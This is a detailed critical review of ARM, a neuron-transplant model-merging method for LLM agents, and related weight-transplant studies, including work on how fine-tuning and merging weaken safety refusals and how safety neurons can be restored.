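There is no count of invalid JSON for the Qwen3 set, where the office score fell after the transplant. So the only evidence that ARM protects structured output comes from the set of models where the overall office result was also favourable.

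### Does ARM beat the best of three specialists?

Feng and colleagues state that ARM is the only method to surpass the best of the three specialists in both sets. For this comparison, they average the highest specialist score on each of the six benchmarks. A team could get that average by keeping all three models and always sending each task to the right one. ARM scores 44.6 against 44.2 on Qwen3 and 45.7 against 41.2 on Qwen2.5.

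The result depends on the two unfamiliar benchmarks. The four familiar ones are the relevant test of whether one merged model keeps what its specialists learned, and on those ARM scores slightly lower in both sets, with 42.9 against 43.8 and 38.8 against 41.4.

The comparison also leaves out the base model, which a team that kept three specialists would normally still have. Fine-tuning damaged the Qwen2.5 specialists' performance outside their own areas. The base model scored 50.3 on DB-bench and 58.0 on AlfWorld, while the best specialist on each scored 37.7 and 44.0. Adding the base model as a fourth option raises the Qwen2.5 standard from 41.2 to 45.6, which leaves ARM ahead by a tenth of a point. Adding it makes no difference on Qwen3, where at least one specialist beats the base model on every benchmark.

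The Model Stock merge beat the Qwen2.5 specialists before any transplant, with a mean of 43.5, so much of ARM's lead over the specialists in this set comes from that merge. Model Stock can keep a merge close to the base model, and here it seems to have preserved abilities that the specialists had lost.

The specialists' scores also vary with the test settings. Li and colleagues, who trained the specialists, reported 44.0 on OfficeBench for the Qwen3 office specialist and 42.6 for the Qwen2.5 one. Feng and colleagues measured 37.5 and 40.0 for the same specialists. Compared with Li and colleagues' scores, ARM's lead on Qwen3 shrinks from 7.4 points to 0.9, and ARM trails by 2.3 points on Qwen2.5.

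The gap is even larger for the untuned Qwen3-8B on the operating-system tasks, where the two groups report 27.8 and 13.2. Feng and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens on those tasks and to 512 on OfficeBench. This may have cut off some long reasoning, but it is uncertain whether that caused the gap. The comparisons show that the choice of test settings can change a score by more than the transplant did. ARM might also score higher under the other group's settings, so they do not show that the specialists are better.

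### How few tasks lie behind the gains

AlfWorld has 50 tasks, so its rise from 62 to 68 percent on Qwen2.5 means 34 successes instead of 31. Those three tasks account for 44 percent of the transplant's gain in the six-benchmark mean. Without AlfWorld, the mean gain falls from 2.3 to 1.5 points. On Qwen3, the AlfWorld gain is only one task.

The table below gives approximate 95 percent intervals for the main changes, calculated as if each model's results were an independent sample with one run per task. A few of the published scores don't match a whole number of tasks, so some may be averages over several runs, but Feng and colleagues describe no repeated runs and give no error bars.

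| Change after the transplant | Points | Net tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Qwen3 | +9.4 | 9 to 22 | −0.5 to 19.3 |
| Operating system, Qwen3 | +8.3 | 12 | −2.3 to 19.0 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3 | −4.9 | about 5 | −18.3 to 8.5 |
| τ-bench, Qwen2.5 | +5.6 | 6 to 13 | −3.6 to 14.8 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen2.5 | +3.9 | about 4 | −9.2 to 17.0 |
| AlfWorld, Qwen2.5 | +6.0 | 3 | −12.7 to 24.7 |
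| Mean of all six, Qwen3 | +2.8 | | −2.3 to 7.9 |
| Mean of all six, Qwen2.5 | +2.3 | | −2.6 to 7.2 |

The net number of τ-bench tasks is a range because one airline task moves the score by 1 point and one retail task moves it by 0.43.

Each of these intervals includes zero, but combining the two sets of models gives an average τ-bench gain of 7.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 14.3. An improvement was also most likely on τ-bench, because that was where the backbone trailed the specialists most on both Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Better tool use is therefore the best-supported effect of the transplant. The combined gain in the six-benchmark mean is 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 6.1.

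A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow these ranges, perhaps enough to establish the gain in the overall mean. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of comparison with other Qwen3-8B agents. They worked on 168 tasks, almost the same number as in τ-bench, in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. McClendon trained one specialist on easy tasks and one on medium tasks, merged them in two ways, and trained a joint model on both kinds of task.

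The trained models each solved between 12 and 16 percent of the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent for the base model. Paired tests showed no significant difference between any two trained models, with p-values of 0.56 or higher. The two merging methods differed by a net of one task. With samples of this size, a lead of a few percentage points for one merging method may well disappear in a second run.

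McClendon's merges did about as well as joint training, although the two specialists had trained on the same benchmark and so were unlikely to interfere with each other. In the ARM experiment, Feng and colleagues did not train one model on all three specialists' data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining τ-bench gap comes from merging and how much from fitting all three specialists' skills into one 8-billion-parameter model.

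### What the ablations measure

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Feng and colleagues report three ablations, one for each of ARM's main design choices.

They first checked whether the overlap score, AOS, identifies good backbones. Across the six Qwen3 candidates, its correlation with the six-benchmark mean was 0.84, but with only six points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. The rank correlation was 0.986, meaning the two orderings agreed except for one tie. AOS also picked the best of the six Qwen2.5 candidates. Random choice would pick the best candidate in both sets 1 time in 36, so this is fairly good evidence that AOS is useful for choosing a backbone. All these scores come from models before any neurons were copied, so they are not evidence about the transplant.

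The second analysis compared tracing the role spans with tracing the whole response. Tracing only the role spans reduced the share of salient neurons common to several tasks from 61 to 41 percent on Qwen3 and from 50 to 43 percent on Qwen2.5. With less overlap, protection blocks fewer of the neurons ARM would otherwise copy. But the analysis measured overlap, not performance, and Feng and colleagues report no benchmark score for a version of ARM that traces whole responses.

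Noise could also lower the overlap, because a role span has fewer tokens than a full response and therefore gives noisier neuron scores. The overlap is still well above chance. If four independent random sets each contained 10 percent of the neurons, about 15 percent of the neurons in at least one set would be in more than one.

The third analysis does measure performance. Feng and colleagues ran ARM with and without protection at increasing values of $k$, the fraction of neurons in each layer that counts as salient. Both versions got worse as $k$ rose, but the unprotected version got worse faster. So copying more of a specialist's active neurons does not necessarily restore more of its skill, and protection makes the result less sensitive to $k$.

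However, the comparison does not show why protection helps. At any $k$, the unprotected version copies more neurons because it removes none from the donor's list. Its lower score could come from overwriting neurons that other tasks need, as Feng and colleagues argue, or just from changing more of the network. Exempting a random set of neurons of the same size from copying would distinguish between the two explanations.

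The paper does not report a control that copies randomly chosen neurons either, so it does not establish that the most active neurons were the right ones to copy. It also does not compare the transplant with simpler ways of favouring the weak skill, such as giving the customer-service specialist more weight in the average and choosing that weight on the same development set. That would also move the merged model toward the specialist, without any tracing, and it could harm other skills more or less than the transplant did.

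### Follow-up work has not tested ARM itself

Feng and colleagues posted the paper in January 2026, and there appears to be no independent replication. Two later studies discuss ARM and address the same problem, but neither uses it as a baseline. The two studies share two co-authors, so they are not fully independent of each other.

Shao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPatch*, used a similar procedure on agents that work with images. They merged three specialists based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one for web search, one for operating phone and computer screens, and one for inspecting pictures. They chose the backbone by its scores on development tasks instead of by AOS. The backbone was weakest at operating screens, so they repaired that skill in two stages.

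The first stage took the weights that only the screen specialist had changed and moved them 15 percent of the way toward that specialist's values. This raised the mean over six benchmarks from 54.5 to 56.2. The second stage selected neurons based on how active they were, as ARM does, but also on how strongly each one writes to the model's state. It then moved the selected neurons only 2 percent of the way toward the specialist, where ARM would have replaced them completely. This raised the mean by another 0.4 points, to 56.6. Screen operation improved from 39.8 to 41.3 in that stage, while search fell from 51.0 to 49.6.

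Shao and colleagues also ran a control that is missing for ARM, comparing the selected neurons with random ones. The selected neurons did better on screen tasks, 41.3 to 35.7. Without protection, the screen score fell to 36.3 and the overall mean to 54.2. The size of the drop in the screen score is surprising, because protection is supposed to preserve the other skills, not the one being repaired. Some of this may be noise, since the phone benchmark has only 92 test tasks. The study gives some support to choosing and protecting neurons by their activity, but it tested small adjustments, whereas ARM uses complete replacement.

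The other study, *BACAM* by Li and colleagues, confirmed that ordinary merging can badly damage tool use. On 100 multi-turn tool tasks, a Qwen2.5-7B tool specialist succeeded 30 percent of the time and the base model 7 percent. BACAM's merging method, which involves training, reached 38 percent, while every other method tested scored between 0 and 2 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the specialist scored 51 percent, BACAM 41 percent and all the other merges zero. A single merged model can therefore keep most or all of a tool-calling skill, at least when some training is allowed.

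Another BACAM test used a customer-service specialist from the same family as ARM's. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, the specialist scored 47.7 and the merged model 40.9. The merge therefore kept 86 percent of the specialist's score, while ARM kept 65 percent on Qwen3 and 77 percent on Qwen2.5. These figures are only loosely comparable, because BACAM's specialist had extra reinforcement learning and the benchmark was different. BACAM's two scores also match 21 and 18 successes out of 44, a difference of only three tasks.

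## Do transplants of reasoning, language and mathematics skills work?

Researchers have transplanted weights to improve science in other languages, step-by-step reasoning and mathematics, and most reported scores rose. The gains usually closed only a small part of the gap between recipient and donor. None of these experiments compared the chosen weights with an equal number chosen at random. The researchers copied anything from single rows of a matrix to whole matrices, so some results are more relevant to ARM's kind of transplant than others.

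### Restoring science in nine languages

In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a method called ACT to repair Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist that is strong at mathematics in English and Chinese but does badly at science in nine other languages, including Arabic, Korean and Swahili. The donor was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model.

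ACT moves output channels rather than complete neurons. An output channel is one dimension of what a module produces, usually one row of its weight matrix. In the gate and up matrices, each row belongs to one neuron, so ACT can change a neuron's gate row without changing its up row or down column. In the down matrix, each row combines the contributions of every neuron in the layer to one number in the running state. ACT also applies to attention, the token embeddings and the final layer that scores the vocabulary.

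To choose channels, ACT runs both models on the same 1,500 science examples in each language and averages the difference between their outputs over the answer tokens:

$$D_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\,\big|d_i(t) - r_i(t)\big|,$$

where $d_i(t)$ and $r_i(t)$ are the outputs of channel $i$ at token $t$ in the donor and the recipient. A channel that is equally active in both models scores zero, however active it is, whereas ARM would rank it highly. ACT took the top 1 percent of channels for each of the nine languages and combined the nine sets, which together held 4.73 percent of the model's weights. It then moved those weights 40 percent of the way to the donor's values.

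Jin and colleagues compared ACT with ordinary merging, both with and without a short round of fine-tuning afterwards:

| | Mathematics | Science | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Science, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 88.2 | 12.3 | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.6 | 13.4 | 84.0 | 17.1 |
| TIES | 88.4 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 15.7 |
| DARE | 88.6 | 13.2 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 | 85.0 | 19.2 |
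| Donor | 78.0 | 25.5 | | |

Without fine-tuning, ACT raised the science score in all nine languages and closed 28 percent of the gap to the donor, but it lowered the mathematics score by 0.8 points. The ordinary merges barely helped. Jin and colleagues attributed this to the specialist's continued pre-training on mathematics, which had moved its weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning does.

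The science scores are hard to interpret, though. They come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions that Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) translated for *BenchMAX*, a multilingual test suite. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the donor's average of 25.5 is no better than guessing. The donor scored well above that level only in Vietnamese, at 30.6.

The recipient's 12.3 is about half what guessing would give. A model can score that far below chance if many of its responses contain no answer that the scorer recognises. If both models guessed whenever they gave a valid answer, the recipient's score would mean valid answers to about 49 percent of the questions, and ACT's 16.0 would mean 64 percent. The transplant could therefore have produced the whole gain by restoring the answer format, with no improvement in science. Jin and colleagues do not report the number of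 invalid responses, which would help to settle this.

The donor has some scientific ability in English. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists its score as 36.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a selected subset of the questions. But the translated test seems too hard for most models of this size. Huang and colleagues measured 23.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.9 for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over 17 languages. If ACT restored valid answers, that would be useful, and closer to the kind of repair required for a damaged tool call, but it would be poor evidence that ACT had located scientific knowledge.

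The fine-tuning used 1,500 examples for each subject in each of eleven languages, or 33,000 in total. Fine-tuning with ACT averaged 19.2 in science, compared with 16.7 for fine-tuning alone. Scores were higher with ACT in six of the nine languages and lower in three. Telugu, which scored 21.4 with ACT and 11.4 without it, accounts for 44 percent of the average advantage. This version of ACT also moved more of the model, shifting 11.35 percent of the weights 70 percent of the way.

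Jin and colleagues chose such settings with a grid search over as many as 250 combinations and do not mention using a separate set of questions for it. In a test with one fixed scaling factor, ACT recovered more science than TIES and DARE when it moved at most 10 percent of the weights or at least 50 percent, but they claim no advantage in between. DARE is the closest method here to a random control because it keeps a random share of the changes. But it also enlarges the changes it keeps, by a factor of 100 when it keeps 1 percent, and this made the model collapse. Its failure at that setting is therefore little evidence of whether ACT chose the right channels.

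### A skill or a language?

If a transplant is to protect one skill, the weights it moves should matter less for others. Jin and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of channels, 17,505 in each set, for mathematics and science in English and Arabic:

| Pair of channel sets | Shared channels |
|---|---|
| Arabic mathematics and Arabic science | 80.9% |
| English mathematics and English science | 67.6% |
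| English science and Arabic mathematics | 31.3% |
| English science and Arabic science | 26.5% |
| English mathematics and Arabic mathematics | 25.3% |
| English mathematics and Arabic science | 21.0% |

The channels separate by language much more than by subject, although Jin and colleagues describe them as naturally disentangled. Four fifths of the channels ACT would move to repair Arabic science are also among its top channels for Arabic mathematics, whereas two random sets would share about 1 percent. The main experiment would not reveal any damage to Arabic mathematics because it tested mathematics only in English and Chinese.

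Part of the language effect may come from the model's final layer, where each output channel is the score of one vocabulary token. If one model is more likely to produce Arabic words than another, the two will differ on many of these channels whatever the subject.

The separation between subjects is even weaker in models built on LLaMA-2-13B, where the sets for English mathematics, science and code shared 82 to 89 percent of their channels. Jin and colleagues suggest that the final layer may be responsible here too, because it held more of the selected channels.

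They also used ACT to merge three LLaMA-2 specialists, one each for mathematics, science and code. The merged model averaged 41.8, compared with 41.6 for both task arithmetic and DARE. But this version of ACT selected the top 90 percent of channels for each skill, so it was close to an ordinary merge. The lead also disappears when the scores are converted into the number of problems solved. The scores are consistent with tests of 250 mathematics, 448 science and 164 coding problems, the sizes used in BenchMAX. If the tests were those sizes, ACT solved four more coding problems than task arithmetic, but four fewer in mathematics and one fewer in science. Its average was higher only because the coding test is the smallest, so each coding problem counts for more.

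### Moving reasoning neurons

Qwen publishes some of its models in two versions. The Instruct version answers fairly directly, while the Thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning. In *NEX*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Instruct models by copying in neurons from their Thinking counterparts. Several of them had also worked on ARM, and they used the same copying method as Feng and colleagues, replacing all three of each neuron's weight vectors.

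NEX selects neurons based on when they become active as well as how strongly. It divides a chain of reasoning into rows of 32 tokens and counts the neurons in each row that have not been active before. Many newly active neurons suggest that the model is exploring an idea, and few suggest that it is working one out. A hidden Markov model assigns each row to one of these two states, discouraging rapid switching, to mark the boundaries between them. Human annotators agreed with 89.6 percent of the labels.

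NEX then checks whether the neurons that first appeared during exploration stay active in the working-out phase. In one problem about a painted cube, the model drew a grid of painted and unpainted squares, and the neurons that first appeared there supplied 74 percent of the activity in the next phase. In another passage on the same problem, the model tried a count, found a mistake and gave up, and the new neurons supplied none of the later activity.

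If the reuse is above the median for that chain of reasoning, and the rate of new neurons falls, NEX counts the exploration as effective. Otherwise it counts it as redundant. Each neuron builds up effective credit $m_k^+$ and redundant credit $m_k^-$ over 100 problems, and its final weight is

$$w_k = \tanh\left(\log\frac{m_k^+ + \epsilon}{m_k^- + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A neuron with twice as much effective as redundant credit has a weight of 0.6. The rule needs no correct answers, but it measures reuse for all the neurons introduced in a phase together. A neuron that never fires again can therefore earn effective credit if the others introduced with it stay active.

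For the transplant, Chen and colleagues used only the sign of the weight. They copied either all the neurons with positive weights or all those with negative weights, using the 8B and 32B sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family that handles both images and text:

| Model | Effective neurons | Redundant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +7.77 points | −0.13 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +1.99 points | −0.69 points |

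Comparing the two groups is a better test than anything in the ARM experiments, because both groups come from the same donor and contain neurons that were active during reasoning. But Chen and colleagues do not report how many neurons each group contained. If the effective group was much larger, its transplant may have worked better because it copied more of the Thinking model.

Copying more of that model could well help by itself. Chen and colleagues also tested the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and 17 merges of the two, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate amount of exploration. Any change that moves an Instruct model partway towards its Thinking version might therefore raise its score. Copying an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, or every MLP neuron, would show how much the selection rule adds.

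Scores for the original Instruct and Thinking models under the same test settings are also missing, so it is unclear how much of the gap between them the transplant closed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives some idea of the gap's size. On MathVision, which tests mathematics with images, the Thinking version leads by 8.8 points at 8B and 6.8 at 32B. On GPQA, the 32B Thinking model scores 73.1 and the Instruct model 68.9.

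Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues use five benchmarks, four of which are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. If the transplant results are averages over these five, each competition problem solved adds 0.67 points to the average. The gain at 32B would then equal about three more problems solved, and the gain at 8B about twelve. With one run per model and accuracy near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval for a difference between two independent samples would be about plus or minus 10 points. Comparing the models problem by problem would narrow that interval.

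There may also be few dedicated reasoning neurons to copy. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model classified about 3 percent of another model's neurons as specific to reasoning, both before and after reasoning training. This measure is rough and comes from different models. But if reasoning training mostly adjusts existing neurons, a transplant like this one replaces them with slightly different versions and adds little that is new.

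Chen and colleagues protected no neurons and measured only reasoning, so their experiment provides no evidence about whether the Instruct models kept their other skills.

### Copying whole matrices

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied much larger pieces, linear modules such as the entire down matrix of one layer. For each module, they calculated the average size of its outputs at the latest generated token in both models, then copied the modules with the greatest difference. This method can miss modules whose outputs differ greatly. If a module outputs (3, 0) in one model and (0, 3) in the other, the average size is 1.5 in both, so the calculated difference is zero.

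The mathematics experiment paired Phi-3-mini with its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version, and tested them on 50 problems. For each limit on answer length, the donor was whichever model in the pair did better in an initial test. Transplants copied 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 modules, and the reported result is the best of the five.

In their headline result, accuracy doubled from 6 to 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for the donor. The recipient solved three problems, the donor four and the transplanted model six. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the step-by-step solutions the models were prompted to give. With 512 tokens, the transplant raised the recipient's correct answers from 18 to 20, the same number as the donor's.

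The Gemma results at 512 tokens are more informative because the donor was much better than the recipient. The donor solved 15 problems and the recipient solved 3. The best transplant solved 7, closing a third of the gap.

Yoon and colleagues chose the number of modules using the same 50 problems on which they reported the result. The best of five attempts is likely to score higher than the original model even if the transplant has no real effect. Even before correcting for that choice, an exact paired test of the doubling gives a p-value of at least 0.25, the value if the transplant fixed three problems and broke none. For the Gemma gain, the p-value is at least 0.125.

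The transplants were also less local than they appear from the module counts. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers with four linear modules each in its standard implementation, or 128 in total, so copying 64 modules replaces half of them and copying 128 replaces them all.

### Matching neurons across architectures

All these methods copy by position, which requires models with the same layout. *Transport and Merge* addresses the harder case of two models whose layers differ in number or size. Its main experiments transfer knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 1-billion-parameter models for languages with little training data, such as Malay.

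The method looks for channels that behave alike. Both models read the same 2,000 examples, and for each pair of layers it calculates the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between channel $i$ of the small model and channel $j$ of the large one. It then solves an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two sets when an item may be split among several partners:

$$\min_Q \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}(1-\rho_{ij}) - \varepsilon H(Q), \qquad \sum_j Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n'}.$$

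Here $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of channels in the two layers, and $Q_{ij}$ is the share of the total that links channel $i$ to channel $j$. The entropy term $H(Q)$ spreads the links out, which makes the problem easier to solve. Suppose the small layer has two channels, A and B, and the large layer has four. Each channel in the small layer must receive half of the total, and each channel in the large layer must supply a quarter. If channels 1 and 3 in the large layer behave like A, and 2 and 4 behave like B, the plan that best matches similar channels links A equally to 1 and 3, and B equally to 2 and 4.

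The total cost for a pair of layers measures how well they match. A second transport problem uses these costs to decide how much each layer of the small model should draw on each layer of the large one. With $P_{\ell m}$ as the resulting weight for layers $\ell$ and $m$, the update is

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \alpha\, M_\ell \odot \left(\sum_m P_{\ell m}\, Q^{\text{out}}_{\ell m}\, W^{\text{large}}_m \big(Q^{\text{in}}_{\ell m}\big)^{\top} - W_\ell\right).$$

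The two $Q$ matrices translate the large model's weights into the small model's channels. The mask $M_\ell$ limits the change to the 128 most active neurons in each module, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that change. The best values of $\alpha$ were around 0.05 to 0.15, so this is a slight blend rather than the complete replacement used in ARM.

The published formula makes the translated weights far too small. Each row of $Q$ adds up to $1/n$ instead of 1, and the formula multiplies by two such matrices. With 2,048 channels on each side, no translated weight could be larger than about one four-millionth of the largest original weight. The code may correct for this, but the paper doesn't describe a correction. Without one, the update would do little except shrink the selected weights by 5 to 15 percent.

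The results are nevertheless mostly positive, especially after a final stage in which the researchers trained the small model on data from the target field:

| Target | Before | After fusion | After fusion and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Cantonese | 25.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Thai | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| Finance | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Medicine | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 |

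Each figure is an average over several tests or subject areas. The largest single gain from fusion alone was in Thai school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 50 to 64 percent. The Cantonese scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

Much of this improvement may not have come from the larger model. On the Malay test, the final average was 45.9 with a 1B source, which is no bigger than the target, 46.5 with an 8B source and 46.9 with a 32B source. The 1B source therefore gave about 87 percent of the gain from the 8B one. The training stage may explain much of the rest of the improvement. *Transport and Merge* reports that its method did better than ordinary fine-tuning and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), but it gives those results only on a normalised scale that doesn't show the size of the advantage. It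 also has no test with randomly matched neurons, which would show whether the correspondences matter.

### Choosing neurons by the size of their weights

An earlier method selects neurons by the size of their weights rather than by their activations. In *Model Fusion via Neuron Transplantation*, Öz, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers from different random starting weights and placed them side by side in one large network. They then cut each layer back to its original size by keeping only the neurons with the largest weights, and fine-tuned the result on the full training data.

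This avoids the problem of neuron order, since the neurons never have to line up. But it cuts many of the connections that the remaining neurons depended on, so accuracy drops until the network is fine-tuned. Of two simple networks that read house numbers, the better one scored 82.6 percent. The combined network scored 77.9 percent before fine-tuning and 84.4 percent after, close to the 84.6 percent from running both networks and averaging their outputs. Combining two larger ResNet18 networks reduced accuracy on a 100-category test from 63.9 percent to 1.1 percent, which is chance level, and fine-tuning then raised it to 74.1 percent.

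The extra training probably accounts for much of the final improvement. In another experiment with VGG11 networks and 100 categories, averaging the weights scored 13.5 percent before fine-tuning and the transplant scored 36.0, but afterward they scored nearly the same (60.2 and 60.5). When Öz and colleagues trained the networks to imitate the pair's combined outputs instead, one of the original networks did about as well as the transplanted one.

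The method is also unsuitable for the closely related models that ARM combines. When Öz and colleagues merged a network with itself, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 67.6 percent, because the method kept two copies of each large neuron and discarded the small ones. Copying neurons by position would have left the network unchanged.

### The experiments compared

| Experiment | What moved | How it was chosen | Main result | Main weakness |
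|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, by Jin and colleagues | Output channels, 40% of the way to the donor | Largest activation difference | Science from 12.3 to 16.0; donor 25.5 | All scores at or below chance |
| NEX, by Chen and colleagues | Complete MLP neurons | Reuse after exploration | +7.77 points at 8B, +1.99 at 32B | Group sizes and donor scores missing |
| Yoon and colleagues | Whole linear modules | Largest difference in average output size | 3 of 50 problems to 6; donor 4 | Best of five sizes, chosen on the test problems |
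| *Transport and Merge* | Blends of matched neurons | Most active neurons in the recipient | Malay from 41.7 to 44.5, or 46.5 with training | A 1B source did almost as well as an 8B one |
| Öz and colleagues | Complete neurons from separately trained networks | Largest weights | 82.6 to 84.4 after fine-tuning | Needs retraining; fails on near-identical models |

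## Can transplants restore or protect safe behaviour?

Copying weights from a safer model can restore many of the refusals that a language model lost in fine-tuning, sometimes with almost no loss of other skills. But the copied weights can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Protecting refusals during a merge can also weaken other skills. In one experiment, the merged model became much safer but kept almost none of the mathematics specialist's advantage on school problems.

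Models learn to refuse harmful requests and give sound medical advice, just as they learn to write tool calls. Developers teach refusals mainly after pre-training, and later fine-tuning and merging can alter the same weights. ARM has no calibration task for either skill, and none of the six benchmarks Feng and colleagues used measures them, so ARM could weaken refusals without lowering any reported score. To protect refusals, an engineer would have to add refusing as a fifth task with its own calibration transcripts.

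### What fine-tuning and merging do to refusals

Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (*SafeMERGE*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. Fine-tuning on biomedical questions instead raised it to 23.5 percent. A specialist model may therefore be less safe even before merging. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, 2024) reported that merging can pass the problem on.

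How much merging weakens safety depends on the model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models and tested each one on the same 400 harmful requests. Mistral-7B complied with 48 percent before merging and 51 to 65 percent afterwards, even when the added skill was mathematics. Compliance fell when mathematics was added to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though mostly because of how the automatic judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The four merge methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other.

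This conflicts with the SafeMERGE results, in which mathematics training made both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B less safe. Merging at full strength doesn't explain the difference, because adding a whole task vector to its own base model reproduces the specialist. The two groups used different training runs, requests and judges, so a safety result for one mathematics specialist may not hold for another.

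The choice of base model matters too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when instruction-tuned models were merged with their own pre-trained versions, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to around the pre-trained model's level. An operator that keeps a merge close to its base, such as Model Stock, should therefore help preserve refusals if the base already has them, and weaken them if the base is a raw pre-trained model.

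Two safety skills can also interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of adversarial requests, close to the 88 percent refused by the copy trained for refusal, but grading accuracy fell from 77 percent to at most 12.9 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade at all.

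The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to that difference. Training the refusal specialist on less data reduced the difference, but three of the four merges still scored no higher than 10.5 percent on grading. A merged model's high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that it can still judge how harmful a request is.

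### Finding safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity changes with safety training. They compared a model that had learned to follow instructions with a version that had gone through further safety training. Both read the same prompts and responses, and each neuron's score was the typical size of the difference between its two activations:

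$$c_i = \sqrt{\operatorname*{mean}_t \big(a_i^{\text{safe}}(t) - a_i^{\text{start}}(t)\big)^2},$$

where the mean is over the response tokens. Like ACT's channel score, this measures the change between two models, not activity itself.

To test the top 20,000 neurons, the researchers ran both models side by side. At every token, they replaced those neurons' activations in the less safe model with the safer model's values, and the less safe model then generated the next token. These neurons made up 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

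Chen, Wang and colleagues report that this restored over 90 percent of the safer model's performance, as judged by a model that scores how harmful a response is. That figure is based on the final scores. The recovery was 81 to 102 percent of the gap between the two models on one set of harmful requests, and 71 to 82 percent on HarmBench, a harder set. Using the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect, which is strong evidence that the chosen neurons matter.

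However, the set-up made a clear result more likely. The training method could only rescale MLP activations, so all the safety training had to act through the MLP neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change attention and the neurons' own weights, but Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test a model trained that way.

They also found that many neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. In a version of Llama-2 trained for helpfulness, they pasted in the safety-trained model's activations for about 15,000 shared neurons. The harm score improved by 12.9 points, but the helpfulness score fell by 3.5. The other two models showed the same trade-off. Leaving a shared neuron untouched, as ARM does, cannot produce the activity that each skill requires.

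### Copying safety weights back

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, edited weights instead of activations. Their method, neuron-level safety realignment, repairs models after fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product it adds to them. The method has four steps:

1. It builds a donor that is safer than the original model. If $W_0$ holds the LoRA weights after basic training on safe answers and $W_a$ those after further safety training, the donor's are $W_a + 0.9\,(W_a - W_0)$. A weight that rose from 0.010 to 0.012 becomes 0.0138.
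2. It runs the donor on safety examples, finds the main patterns in each layer's output, and selects the 20 percent of weights that contribute most to them.
3. It compares these weights in the donor and the fine-tuned model. The less similar they are in a layer, the more likely it is to repair that layer.
4. It overwrites the selected weights in those layers with the donor's.

The selected weights that Yi and colleagues call neurons are individual entries of the LoRA matrices, whereas ARM copies complete hidden units.

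The main test used Llama-3-8B and training sets of 1,000 examples, 5 percent of them harmful:

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful responses before repair | After repair | Task accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 56.6% | 20.4% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| News topics | 55.7% | 19.7% | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| School mathematics | 53.2% | 15.4% | 51.0% | 55.6% |

The repair also cut harmful responses from 53.1 to 18.4 percent on Mistral-7B, but only from 56.3 to 36.4 percent on Qwen2-7B.

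More than half the improvement came from exaggerating the donor's safety training, which made the model safer than it had been before the harmful fine-tuning. In a separate comparison on the news task, an ordinary donor reduced harmful responses to 44.4 percent, and the exaggerated donor reduced them to 29.9 percent. On the mathematics task, the figures were 41.5 and 25.1 percent. The exaggerated donor's results were also about 10 points worse here than in the main test, although the stated settings are the same, so differences of that size between methods should be interpreted cautiously.

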